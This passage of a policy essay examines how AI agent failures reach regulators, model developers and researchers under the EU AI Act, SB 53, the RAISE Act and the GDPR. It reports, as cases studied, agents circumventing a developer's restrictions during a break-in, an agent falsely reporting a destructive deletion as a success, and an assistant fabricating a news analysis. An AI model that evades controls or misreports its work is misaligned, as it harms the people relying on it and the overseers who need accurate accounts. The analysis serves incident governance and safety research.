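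Their article appeared within weeks of the event, and more information followed without a clear legal order. Perez records that by the end of August, OpenAI had published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had published an independent investigation. So the episode doesn't show that only a law can get this information out. But the case is unusual because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and many people were asking who was behind it, whereas nobody outside the retailer is asking about its customer database.

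### The EU's duties, from log to authority

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others do sensitive work listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these duties and postponed most of them.

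Cleaning up a customer database is not on either list. To see how the duties would work, suppose the retailer uses a similar agent for recruitment and asks it to merge duplicate job applications. The agent again treats a household as one person, so when a married couple has applied, it keeps the husband's application and discards the wife's.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets out a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For other systems, it doesn't mention prompts, outputs or a model's reasoning. The recruitment agent's maker might therefore argue that timings and tool names are enough, though they would reveal little about why the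 wives' applications disappeared. Technical standards could settle the point, but by October 2026 only one of those planned for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. LangSmith and Datadog keep traces for about two weeks by default, and even LangSmith's extended limit of 180 days is just short of six calendar months. If the retailer relied on its traces to comply, it would have to export them.

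**Notice from the deployer (Article 26(5)).** Deployers must monitor a high-risk system as its instructions describe. A deployer that has reason to think normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. In the recruitment case, the retailer would have to tell two outside parties about a failure it could otherwise keep to itself.

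The model developer might still not hear about the failure. The Act's "provider" is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, which here means the application maker. Article 26 doesn't require the retailer to contact the company that trained the model, and the application maker's report goes to an authority. The application maker has good reason to contact the developer if it wants the model fixed, but it could instead change its own instructions to the model.

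The gap is smaller where one company makes both the model and the application. Under the omnibus, that company will generally send its serious-incident reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can also order the company to preserve data, and can inspect its premises and copy its records.

**Monitoring by the provider (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers supply. If several customers' recruitment agents discarded wives' applications, the provider should be able to see the pattern. Legislators originally wanted a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2, 2027.

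**Serious-incident reports (Article 73).** The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's four categories: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. Discarding the wives' applications would probably fall into the third category, because EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring.

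*Article 73* generally requires a report within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" of EU laws that protect individuals' interests. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, before the deadline. The first report can be incomplete if a full one follows.

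After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hamper a later search for causes until it has told the authority. This rule matters for AI agents because engineers often respond to a failure by first rewriting the agent's instructions, and nobody can then rerun the system as it was.

According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft reporting form has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system. An authority would learn much more about the AI from a form like this than from an ordinary breach notice, but it still wouldn't have the trace. To learn that the model had treated each couple as one person, the authority would need a good description from the provider or a copy of the relevant records.

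### Which EU duties apply today

Providers and deployers don't yet have to follow the rules on logging capability, log retention and deployers' notices. The omnibus moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready.

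Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. In practice they seem to bind almost nobody yet, because both concern high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems start only with the postponed sections. The European Union also exempted high-risk systems already on the market when those sections start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

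The exemption could last for years. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in 2026 may stay outside the Act after December 2027, and so may new copies of it, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But makers of AI agents often replace the underlying model, and it's unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

Guidance on serious incidents is also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. In a notice dated September 26, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission presented a draft with a reporting template and invited comments by November 7. It doesn't appear to have published a final version since then.

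Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The chapter that contains it has applied since August 2025.

Lawyers and compliance specialists don't fully agree on how far the Act's incident duties reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training firm, suggests that OpenAI filed its report without a clear obligation to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

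### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

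A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
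- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

New York's RAISE Act also applies to the developers of very powerful models. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition. An earlier version had a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and the duties are scheduled to start in January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

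Neither California nor New York requires deployers to report anything. California's Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public, so the retailer could volunteer one, but only about an event on the list above. The developers' duty to report doesn't help much with failures at customers' companies, because a developer can report only what it finds out, and neither law requires deployers to tell it.

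Arnold and Llerena tested the shared definition against the July incident. Nobody died and the damage was limited, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't clear whether they had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to finish their task. The incident happened during a test, but the test wasn't designed to make the agents attack a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass injury.

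All these conditions have to hold at once. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive, or how much risk its behaviour revealed, until someone has investigated. Companies therefore don't have to report until they know the answer, even though the report would help to find it. Even then, the report needs little more than the date and a brief summary.

### What the retailer would have to report

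None of the AI laws described so far would cover the retailer's actual failure, the deletion of 1,200 customer accounts. Data protection law is a closer fit. The GDPR counts accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach if it results from a failure of security, and EU regulators' guidance includes accidental deletion. The retailer has customers in France, so it should at least keep an internal record of what happened to their data, the effects and the repair. The French regulator can ask to see that record.

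Under the GDPR, the retailer must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A two-day loss of access to a shopping account may not pose enough risk to require notice. The case for notifying is stronger if some of the 20 permanently deleted accounts were French and held store credit. The retailer would have to tell the customers directly only if the risk to them were high.

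A notice to the regulator describes the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the company has done about them. The retailer could truthfully write that an automated tool deleted accounts by mistake. It would not have to name the model or explain that it had confused households with people. The regulator could ask for more, but it has no particular reason to pass the answer to a model developer.

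The Californian customers have less protection. California's breach law applies when someone acquires personal information without authorisation, and in this case nobody did. The retailer might therefore have to report the loss of a French customer's account but not a Californian's, although the same command deleted both.

Some other laws require deployers in particular sectors to report failures, whether or not AI was involved. Banks in the EU must report major computer failures under the financial sector's resilience rules, and companies in critical sectors must report significant cyber incidents under a separate directive. US hospitals must notify not only the Food and Drug Administration but also the device's manufacturer when a medical device may have played a part in a death. None of these laws would cover an ordinary retailer.

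Under another EU law, manufacturers of software and other digital products have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The application maker may be one of these manufacturers, since its agent runs on the retailer's servers, but a model's bad judgement probably doesn't count as a security incident.

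| Law | Who would report | Would the retailer's failure trigger it? | What a report would say about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer to provider and authority; provider to authority | No, the clean-up isn't a high-risk use | Data about the system, if the draft form survives |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer of a very powerful model | Almost certainly not; the developer also doesn't know about it | Relevant information about the incident and possible fixes |
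| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer of a very powerful model | No | Little more than a date and a short summary |
| GDPR | Retailer | Internal record, probably; notice to the regulator, perhaps | Nothing specific to AI required |
| California breach law | Retailer | No, nobody acquired the data | Nothing specific to AI required |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Application maker, if it counts as a manufacturer | Probably not | Details of a security fault, if there were one |

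So the retailer might comply with every one of these laws without the developer learning anything. In the recruitment version, an authority would at least receive a report about the AI system once the EU's postponed duties apply. A legal duty could do more only if it covered ordinary business uses, applied to deployers and required them to send the relevant details to someone who could change the model.

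### Objections and replies

Critics say the current laws define reportable failures too narrowly to be useful. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies must report only deaths and enormous damage, the government will mostly be told what it already knows from the news. They would base the duty on how much the government or the public could learn from a report. The duty would then cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if they caused no harm.

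Bommasani and colleagues defend starting with a short list of reportable events. They say that broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones, while a short list makes reports more consistent and comparable. This is reasonable as long as the list produces enough reports to learn from. California's list may not, because its events are so rare that officials could wait years for a report and would have no evidence for widening the list. Even Arnold and Llerena's broader duty is aimed at the largest developers and would probably leave out the retailer.

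The definitions in the EU AI Act and from the OECD also leave out near misses, because they depend on harm that has happened. SB 53's deception category, however, can apply before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the EU and OECD definitions with that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, which also accepts events that nearly caused harm. They found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although other high-risk industries track theirs routinely.

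A legal duty to report every near miss would be hard to define and harder to obey. A busy agent might make dozens of mistakes a day that a person or a second program catches. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. The retailer might then add one line to a quarterly summary, saying that a model confused households with individuals and staff restored the records from a backup. That line would take little effort to write, and it would include the detail missing from every report in the table.

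Cost has been the most influential objection in Europe. According to the omnibus, complying with the Act was more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU has still not dealt with the cause, which she sees as the Act demanding too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time.

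Bommasani and colleagues reply that a reporting duty costs little compared with most regulation, because a company pays only when something goes wrong, and less serious events can require less paperwork. But the agency that receives the reports needs staff to investigate them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the US will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice during an emergency and the details later, much as the EU already allows.

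These replies deal with the cost of writing a report. Finding the failure can cost more, and a duty to report is of little use if the company never notices the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The retailer learned of its failure from angry customers. A reporting law for deployers would have to either assume a lot of monitoring that many small companies don't do or require it and accept the expense.

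A reporting duty could also encourage companies to avoid learning about failures. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, a company has a reason to do a poor one or none. The same incentive applies to logs. A retailer worried about reporting could turn off content capture, let its traces expire after two weeks and truthfully say that it didn't know why the accounts had vanished. The EU's minimum retention period partly addresses this, but it doesn't guarantee that the logs contain anything useful.

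Companies also complain about overlapping reporting rules. A bank whose AI system wrongly refused loans after a computer fault could have to report under the AI Act, the financial resilience rules and the GDPR, each with its own form, deadline and authority. The Commission asked for examples of such overlaps when it published its draft guidance. *Article 73* already deals with some of them. If a provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A similar rule applies to medical devices.

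The European Union went further in the omnibus, moving machinery largely under its own sector's law and letting the Commission relax some of the Act's requirements, including those on logs, for Annex I products whose sector rules give equal protection. This makes sense, because companies shouldn't have to report one failure to three authorities. But details about the AI could be lost if the only remaining report is on a form designed for power cuts or stolen data. A shared form with a few questions about the model, its instructions and its tools would avoid most of the duplication and keep those details.

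Sharing reports between governments raises similar problems. Arnold and Llerena want US officials to receive relevant reports from the EU's AI Office, and point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows this under a confidentiality agreement. Some US state laws make sharing harder by restricting what the state can do with information about companies' internal use of AI. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, which it hopes countries will use as a benchmark.

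A common reporting form won't help much if governments require reports of different events. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and the caller dies. Once the EU's postponed rules apply, the provider will have at most ten days to report the death. California would not count the same death as a critical safety incident unless it involved something like stolen model weights or a developer losing control of its model, so the state would probably have no report to share.

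## The case for confidential exchanges and researcher access

Two other proposals, confidential exchanges and structured researcher access, would reveal failures without the threat of a fine. Companies in a confidential exchange pool reports of what went wrong so they can learn from each other. Structured researcher access would let outside scientists study companies' logs on agreed terms. Supporters of both think companies will share more if nobody can use what they share against them. So far, the confidential exchanges deal mainly with attacks on AI systems, and the retailer's mistaken clean-up was not an attack. Researcher access is still mostly a proposal.

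### Why confidentiality might help

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper from an industry body of six large AI companies, distinguishes information sharing from formal incident reports to an authority. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and can include warnings that no law covers. The forum thinks near misses should usually be handled through information sharing. It shares Bommasani and colleagues' worry that important reports would be lost among the rest under a broad legal duty to report, and adds that such a duty could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

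The forum also warns that companies will share less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. In the recruitment case, once the EU's postponed rules apply, a dated entry would show when the retailer knew about the discarded applications, and so when the 15-day reporting period could have begun. The retailer's lawyers would probably hold the entry back until they had worked out what the law required.

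The forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting laws, since those laws apply to them. But McGregor (2026), who heads the group behind the public AI Incident Database, describes a similar problem in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop held by the US standards institute NIST. McGregor points out that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but that the same records bear on product liability. Security is "commercially simpler", and companies already work together on it. This makes sense, because a company that reports a hacker is reporting someone else's wrongdoing, while the retailer would be reporting its own mistake.

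### What the existing venues accept

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through the Frontier Model Forum under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break in; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including testing models and generating training data to close known safety gaps. The forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

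Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum's 2026 paper says this sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any.

The agreement mentions flaws that may compromise a model's "intended functionality". Read generously, that includes a model wrongly treating a household as one person. But the forum's examples all involve somebody attacking or manipulating the model. Only members can contribute, so the retailer would have to persuade its model developer to raise the problem.

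**MITRE's AI Incident Sharing.** MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, launched a website for AI incidents in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a safe space in which trusted contributors send and receive anonymised data, and compares it with ASIAS, a programme MITRE runs for sharing aviation safety data. Its partners from the beginning included large deployers such as Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Microsoft.

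Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE's AI incident sharing initiative. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes membership as a company's reward for submitting, but MITRE promises only to consider the company for membership. The reports follow a standard format for cyber threats, and Colter and colleagues list the attacker among the details worth sharing. The retailer's failure had no attacker. The retailer could probably still submit a report, but its readers would mostly be security staff looking for hostile activity.

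The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries already have such centres, where companies warn each other about attacks. The banks' centre was another of MITRE's partners. The AI centre would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, so even if it works as planned, a report about duplicate customer accounts would be of little use there.

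The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one before adding it. The database covers accidents as well as attacks, but everything in it is public. The OECD's monitor collects incidents mainly from news stories. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the monitor as mostly automated and adding about 330 reports a month. The retailer's failure would appear in the monitor only if a journalist wrote about it.

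| Venue | Who can contribute | What it takes | Who sees it | Could the retailer use it? | Could its observability vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Members | No | No |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Incidents in working AI systems, mainly attacks | Approved members, with names removed | Yes, but it's a poor fit | Yes, if the customer agrees |
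| US centre for AI, as proposed | Mainly critical infrastructure operators | Security threats | Participants | Probably not | Perhaps, for attacks |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harms and near misses of all kinds | Everyone | Yes, in public | Yes, if the customer agrees |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers the reports | Incidents in the news | Everyone | Only through the press | Only through the press |

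None of these venues lists traces among the things it collects. They collect descriptions of events, which somebody has to write after finding out what happened. The retailer's options are a confidential form meant for attacks and a public database, and it has little reason to use either. NIST's *AI Incident Response* proposes separate guidance for misuse and malfunction, which may narrow the gap a little, but it focuses on national security and public safety, and guidance doesn't create an exchange.

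An exchange for ordinary failures could copy MITRE's arrangement, in which companies that contribute may get to read what others sent. The retailer's entry could briefly list the model and its version, the task, the mistaken assumption about shared addresses, the false message of success, and the fact that customers found the error. Someone would then have to send the entry to the model developer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is responsible for receiving it or acting on it.

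Confidential sharing also leaves the public out. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* objects that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly rely on disclosure "behind closed doors", which can't create public trust by itself. Large technology companies founded Partnership on AI, a non-profit, so the objection doesn't come only from outside the industry. An exchange could publish summaries of common failures without naming the companies, but readers would have to trust whoever wrote them.

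### What researchers study, and what they can't see

Researchers who want to check such summaries would need the underlying records. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much research deals with AI in actual use. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

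They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. To avoid double counting, they split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Only 67 of the companies' papers (about 4%) and 217 of the universities' (about 6%) matched the search. These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 on safety.

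The companies' safety work concentrates on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. They produced only 9 papers on medicine, 8 on misinformation and 6 on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery. Neither they nor the universities produced any on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. But the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000, so the companies' choice of subjects has a lot of influence on the field.

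The 4% figure is rough. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients, while any abstract with the word "financial" counted towards finance. A paper on medical AI also may not use records from a real hospital. In a more direct check, Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and found that only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use, though many papers were hard to classify.

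Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday failures on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A count of papers can't distinguish these causes from a lack of access. Their point about access is still convincing, because companies hold prompts, error traces and measures of how people use their products, while outsiders work from press reports and a few collections of chats. A university team studying how agents handle duplicate records would have almost no data.

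### Opening the traces

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies with high-risk applications provide a secure connection carrying event logs, traces of what the system did, and a description of the model. The logs would have statistical noise added to protect privacy, and the description would include the model's version, training methods and known limits. With this data, researchers could connect a failure to the model that produced it. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed.

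Strauss and colleagues argue that companies could do this with little effort because OpenTelemetry, LangSmith, Langfuse and Weights & Biases, another monitoring tool, already use similar trace formats. They are right that similar formats make the technical connection easy, but a common format doesn't ensure that traces include content. A researcher connected to a company that kept OpenTelemetry's defaults would get little more than times and tool names. The proposal is also limited to high-risk applications, so it might not cover the retailer's clean-up.

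Their other condition is legal protection through a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from certain legal claims if they meet its requirements. Companies would want one because logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and researchers would want one because companies sometimes threaten them. Strauss and colleagues compare their idea to US banking law, under which banks must report suspicious transactions or face penalties, and nobody can sue them over a report made in good faith. But a safe harbour alone may achieve much less if companies need both the penalties and the protection to be willing to share.

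If the retailer gave its trace to a university, it might want a safe harbour to protect it from claims that it had broken a promise of confidentiality, and to stop the 20 customers who lost their accounts from using the trace in court. The first protection is easier to defend, because customers shouldn't lose a valid claim just because the retailer helped a researcher. A law could perhaps bar the use of the university's copy in court and leave the retailer's own records open to a court order.

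### Three routes from consumer chats to company traces

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, describes three ways for researchers to get data on how people use AI. Users can donate their chats, companies can publish statistics, or companies can give researchers direct access to logs. The report covers consumer chatbots but not services for businesses, because those raise additional problems of trade secrecy. Each method would work differently for a company's traces.

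A person can donate a chat by downloading and sharing it, by allowing a researcher to fetch it from the AI company, or by installing a browser extension that copies it. The WildChat project gave people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to donate their conversations. It found that publicly available jailbreak prompts worked about 70% of the time.

The technical part is easier for a company, which can export traces from its monitoring software, but consent is harder. A person who donates a chat usually wrote it, whereas the retailer's trace contains the names and addresses of customers who never used the agent. Nicholas warns that people who donate chats may not be typical of users. This problem could be worse with companies, because those with good monitoring and minor failures would be the most willing to donate.

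Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which users donated the political adverts they saw, citing a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. The regulator replied that the order didn't require this. Nicholas wants lawmakers to make clear that privacy law allows good-faith donation projects and that AI companies won't be liable for permitting them. Similar assurances for deployers would at least make it easier to tell which refusals were really about privacy.

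**Published statistics.** A company can analyse its logs to answer outside experts' questions or identify common uses, then publish the results. Observability vendors are well placed to do this for business use because they serve many deployers. A regulator might ask a vendor how often agents delete more than 1,000 records in one command. The vendor could give a number without naming anyone if its contracts let it analyse customers' traces and enough traces recorded the results of tool calls. The number wouldn't show how many deletions were mistakes.

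Developers already publish some statistics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and use after release was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because 55 of the questions were new and the team had made others stricter. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle.

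The questions on use cover how much people use a model, what they use it for, where they use it, and which companies are its largest customers. The questions on incidents cover security and misuse, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning any accidents in customers' databases. For some questions, the index gives credit to a developer that says it lacks the information and names who has it, which the developer could truthfully do in the retailer's case.

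Partnership on AI's 2026 review is a little more encouraging. It covers 13 developers, a slightly different set, and draws on more than 150 documents. The leading developers made significant progress in publishing information about how people use their models. They made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, while other developers made limited progress. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers also collect feedback on security risks more readily than on other safety concerns, much as the confidential exchanges do.

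Even good counts of failures need to be compared with how much the systems are used. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, where accidents can rise because there are more cars on the road, even as each mile gets safer. The public trackers have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven, but deployers and their vendors do, because their software counts every run.

With consumer chatbots, the developer has the logs and can give researchers direct access. With business use, the deployer or its vendor usually holds the fuller record, so a researcher might need separate agreements with hundreds of companies. Nicholas suggests letting researchers analyse data in a controlled environment without taking it away, or having the company run queries for them. The second option seems to suit businesses better, because a researcher could send the same query to 50 retailers and each could return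 only a count. It is unclear how well such methods protect people and trade secrets.

EU law requires very large online platforms to share some data with approved researchers, and Nicholas thinks a popular chatbot might one day fall under that rule. The rule would not cover an ordinary deployer's traces.

### The vendor doesn't own the traces

The main practical objection is that observability vendors hold traces from many companies in one place, but do so on their customers' behalf. Under the GDPR, such a vendor may generally use the personal data in a trace only as its customer instructs. If it decided on its own to send traces to a university, it would become legally responsible for that decision and probably break its contracts. As a result, application makers may be unable to share data that developers and researchers lack, as Pratt and Tanjaya describe in *Documenting the Impacts of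 Foundation Models*, an earlier study for Partnership on AI.

The retailer has more freedom to share than its vendor does. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected data, with proper safeguards. The retailer can also decide what to do with its own trade secrets. So the vendor's position doesn't rule out sharing, but the retailer has to make the decision.

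A vendor could get that decision through the contract, by asking each new customer for permission to share failure reports with names and business details removed. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend data-sharing agreements and tools that let users consent to research. If sharing were on by default, many small companies would probably leave it on. Large ones would strike out the clause, as the dispute over model traffic suggests, and a vendor that insisted on it might lose them to a competitor. The clause also wouldn't release deployers from promises they have made to their own clients.

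Letting companies choose to donate individual traces looks more promising. After restoring the accounts, the retailer's engineer could open the run, mark it as a failure and add a note that the model had treated people at one address as the same person. The note matters most, because the trace itself records the run as a success. The software could remove names and addresses, and a manager could check the result before the vendor sent it to an exchange and to the model developer. Vendors could reward donors with free storage or access to other companies' reports.

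Donated traces would show that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is, since companies would choose which ones to send. That may be enough for a model developer, who can start building a test from one clear example of a household mistaken for duplicates. A regulator who wanted to know how often agents delete the wrong records would need a sample that the companies hadn't picked.

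## What deployers' logs show that other sources miss

Reporting laws, exchanges and donated traces are worth the effort only if deployers' records contain something that nobody can get more easily elsewhere. One could reasonably argue that they don't, because many failures come from one company's settings or messy data, and other companies would learn little from them. Failures that come from the model might appear anyway in the developer's own tests or traffic.

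The evidence partly supports this. Developers and outside testers find many serious failures without customers' help, particularly security flaws and agents that break rules. It is much harder for them to find a run that only appears to succeed, as in the retailer's case, because the evidence of the mistake appears after the model has finished. But researchers have published very little on traces from businesses' live systems, so it is unclear how common such failures are.

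### Most of the traces researchers read come from tests

Researchers have read thousands of agent traces, mostly from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers. Much of this work starts from MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports that the list is based on more than 1,600 annotated traces across seven software frameworks. MAST groups the failures into poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes from MAST that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as an individual model's errors.

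*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines where errors enter a run and what could have stopped them, based on a full reading of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems in two public research collections. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, or about 60 of the 95 runs, no agent acted on it.

The retailer's trace fits this pattern. The list of matches presumably showed different first names at the same address, and the model deleted the accounts anyway. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an independent judge that reads unused evidence could deal with many such errors, as could settling the terms of the task at the start or making agents recheck their beliefs against the environment. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, and it wouldn't have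 brought back the retailer's accounts.

Reading the raw traces also revealed a kind of failure that the usual labels miss. In 45% of the failures in the hand-built part of one collection, a model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who had only that answer and a label blaming one of the agents couldn't have known this. This finding is a good argument for keeping complete traces, although it comes from test runs.

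Unlike business use, benchmarks come with a check that determines whether the result is right. *Failure as a Process* (2026) notes that most trace studies use tasks from code repositories, where such checks are common. Even these checks can mislead, because the paper also cites work showing that many runs counted as successes got there by brittle trial and error. The retailer had no check, so the agent's false claim of success went unchallenged for two days.

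### Records from live systems

Wu's study is one of the few to follow an agent system in real use. The system is a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, runs on a single Mac. It sends digests and alerts over WhatsApp and Discord, has about 40 scheduled jobs, and can call models from eight providers. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that happened while every automated indicator showed the system as healthy. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person looking at the output caught about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

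In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the source material for a digest. The model wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that didn't exist, and the system sent it out as routine news. Four of the 22 incidents were fabrications of this kind. In another case, part of the system couldn't find a file and ran without its usual filter for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the entry.

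Wu recommends that an incident report state how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. A trace normally contains neither. The retailer would find both in its support tickets, which show that customers noticed the failure after two days.

These are detailed records of one person's assistant, not a sample of what happens in companies. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, classified the failures without an independent check. They included only failures that had been silent for a time, so the 70% figure does not measure the share of all failures that people catch.

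*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger record, Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents (the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite), compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and engineers took longer to contain the incidents (1.12 units of time against 0.65). Microsoft's policy is to hide the actual numbers, so the length of a unit is unknown.

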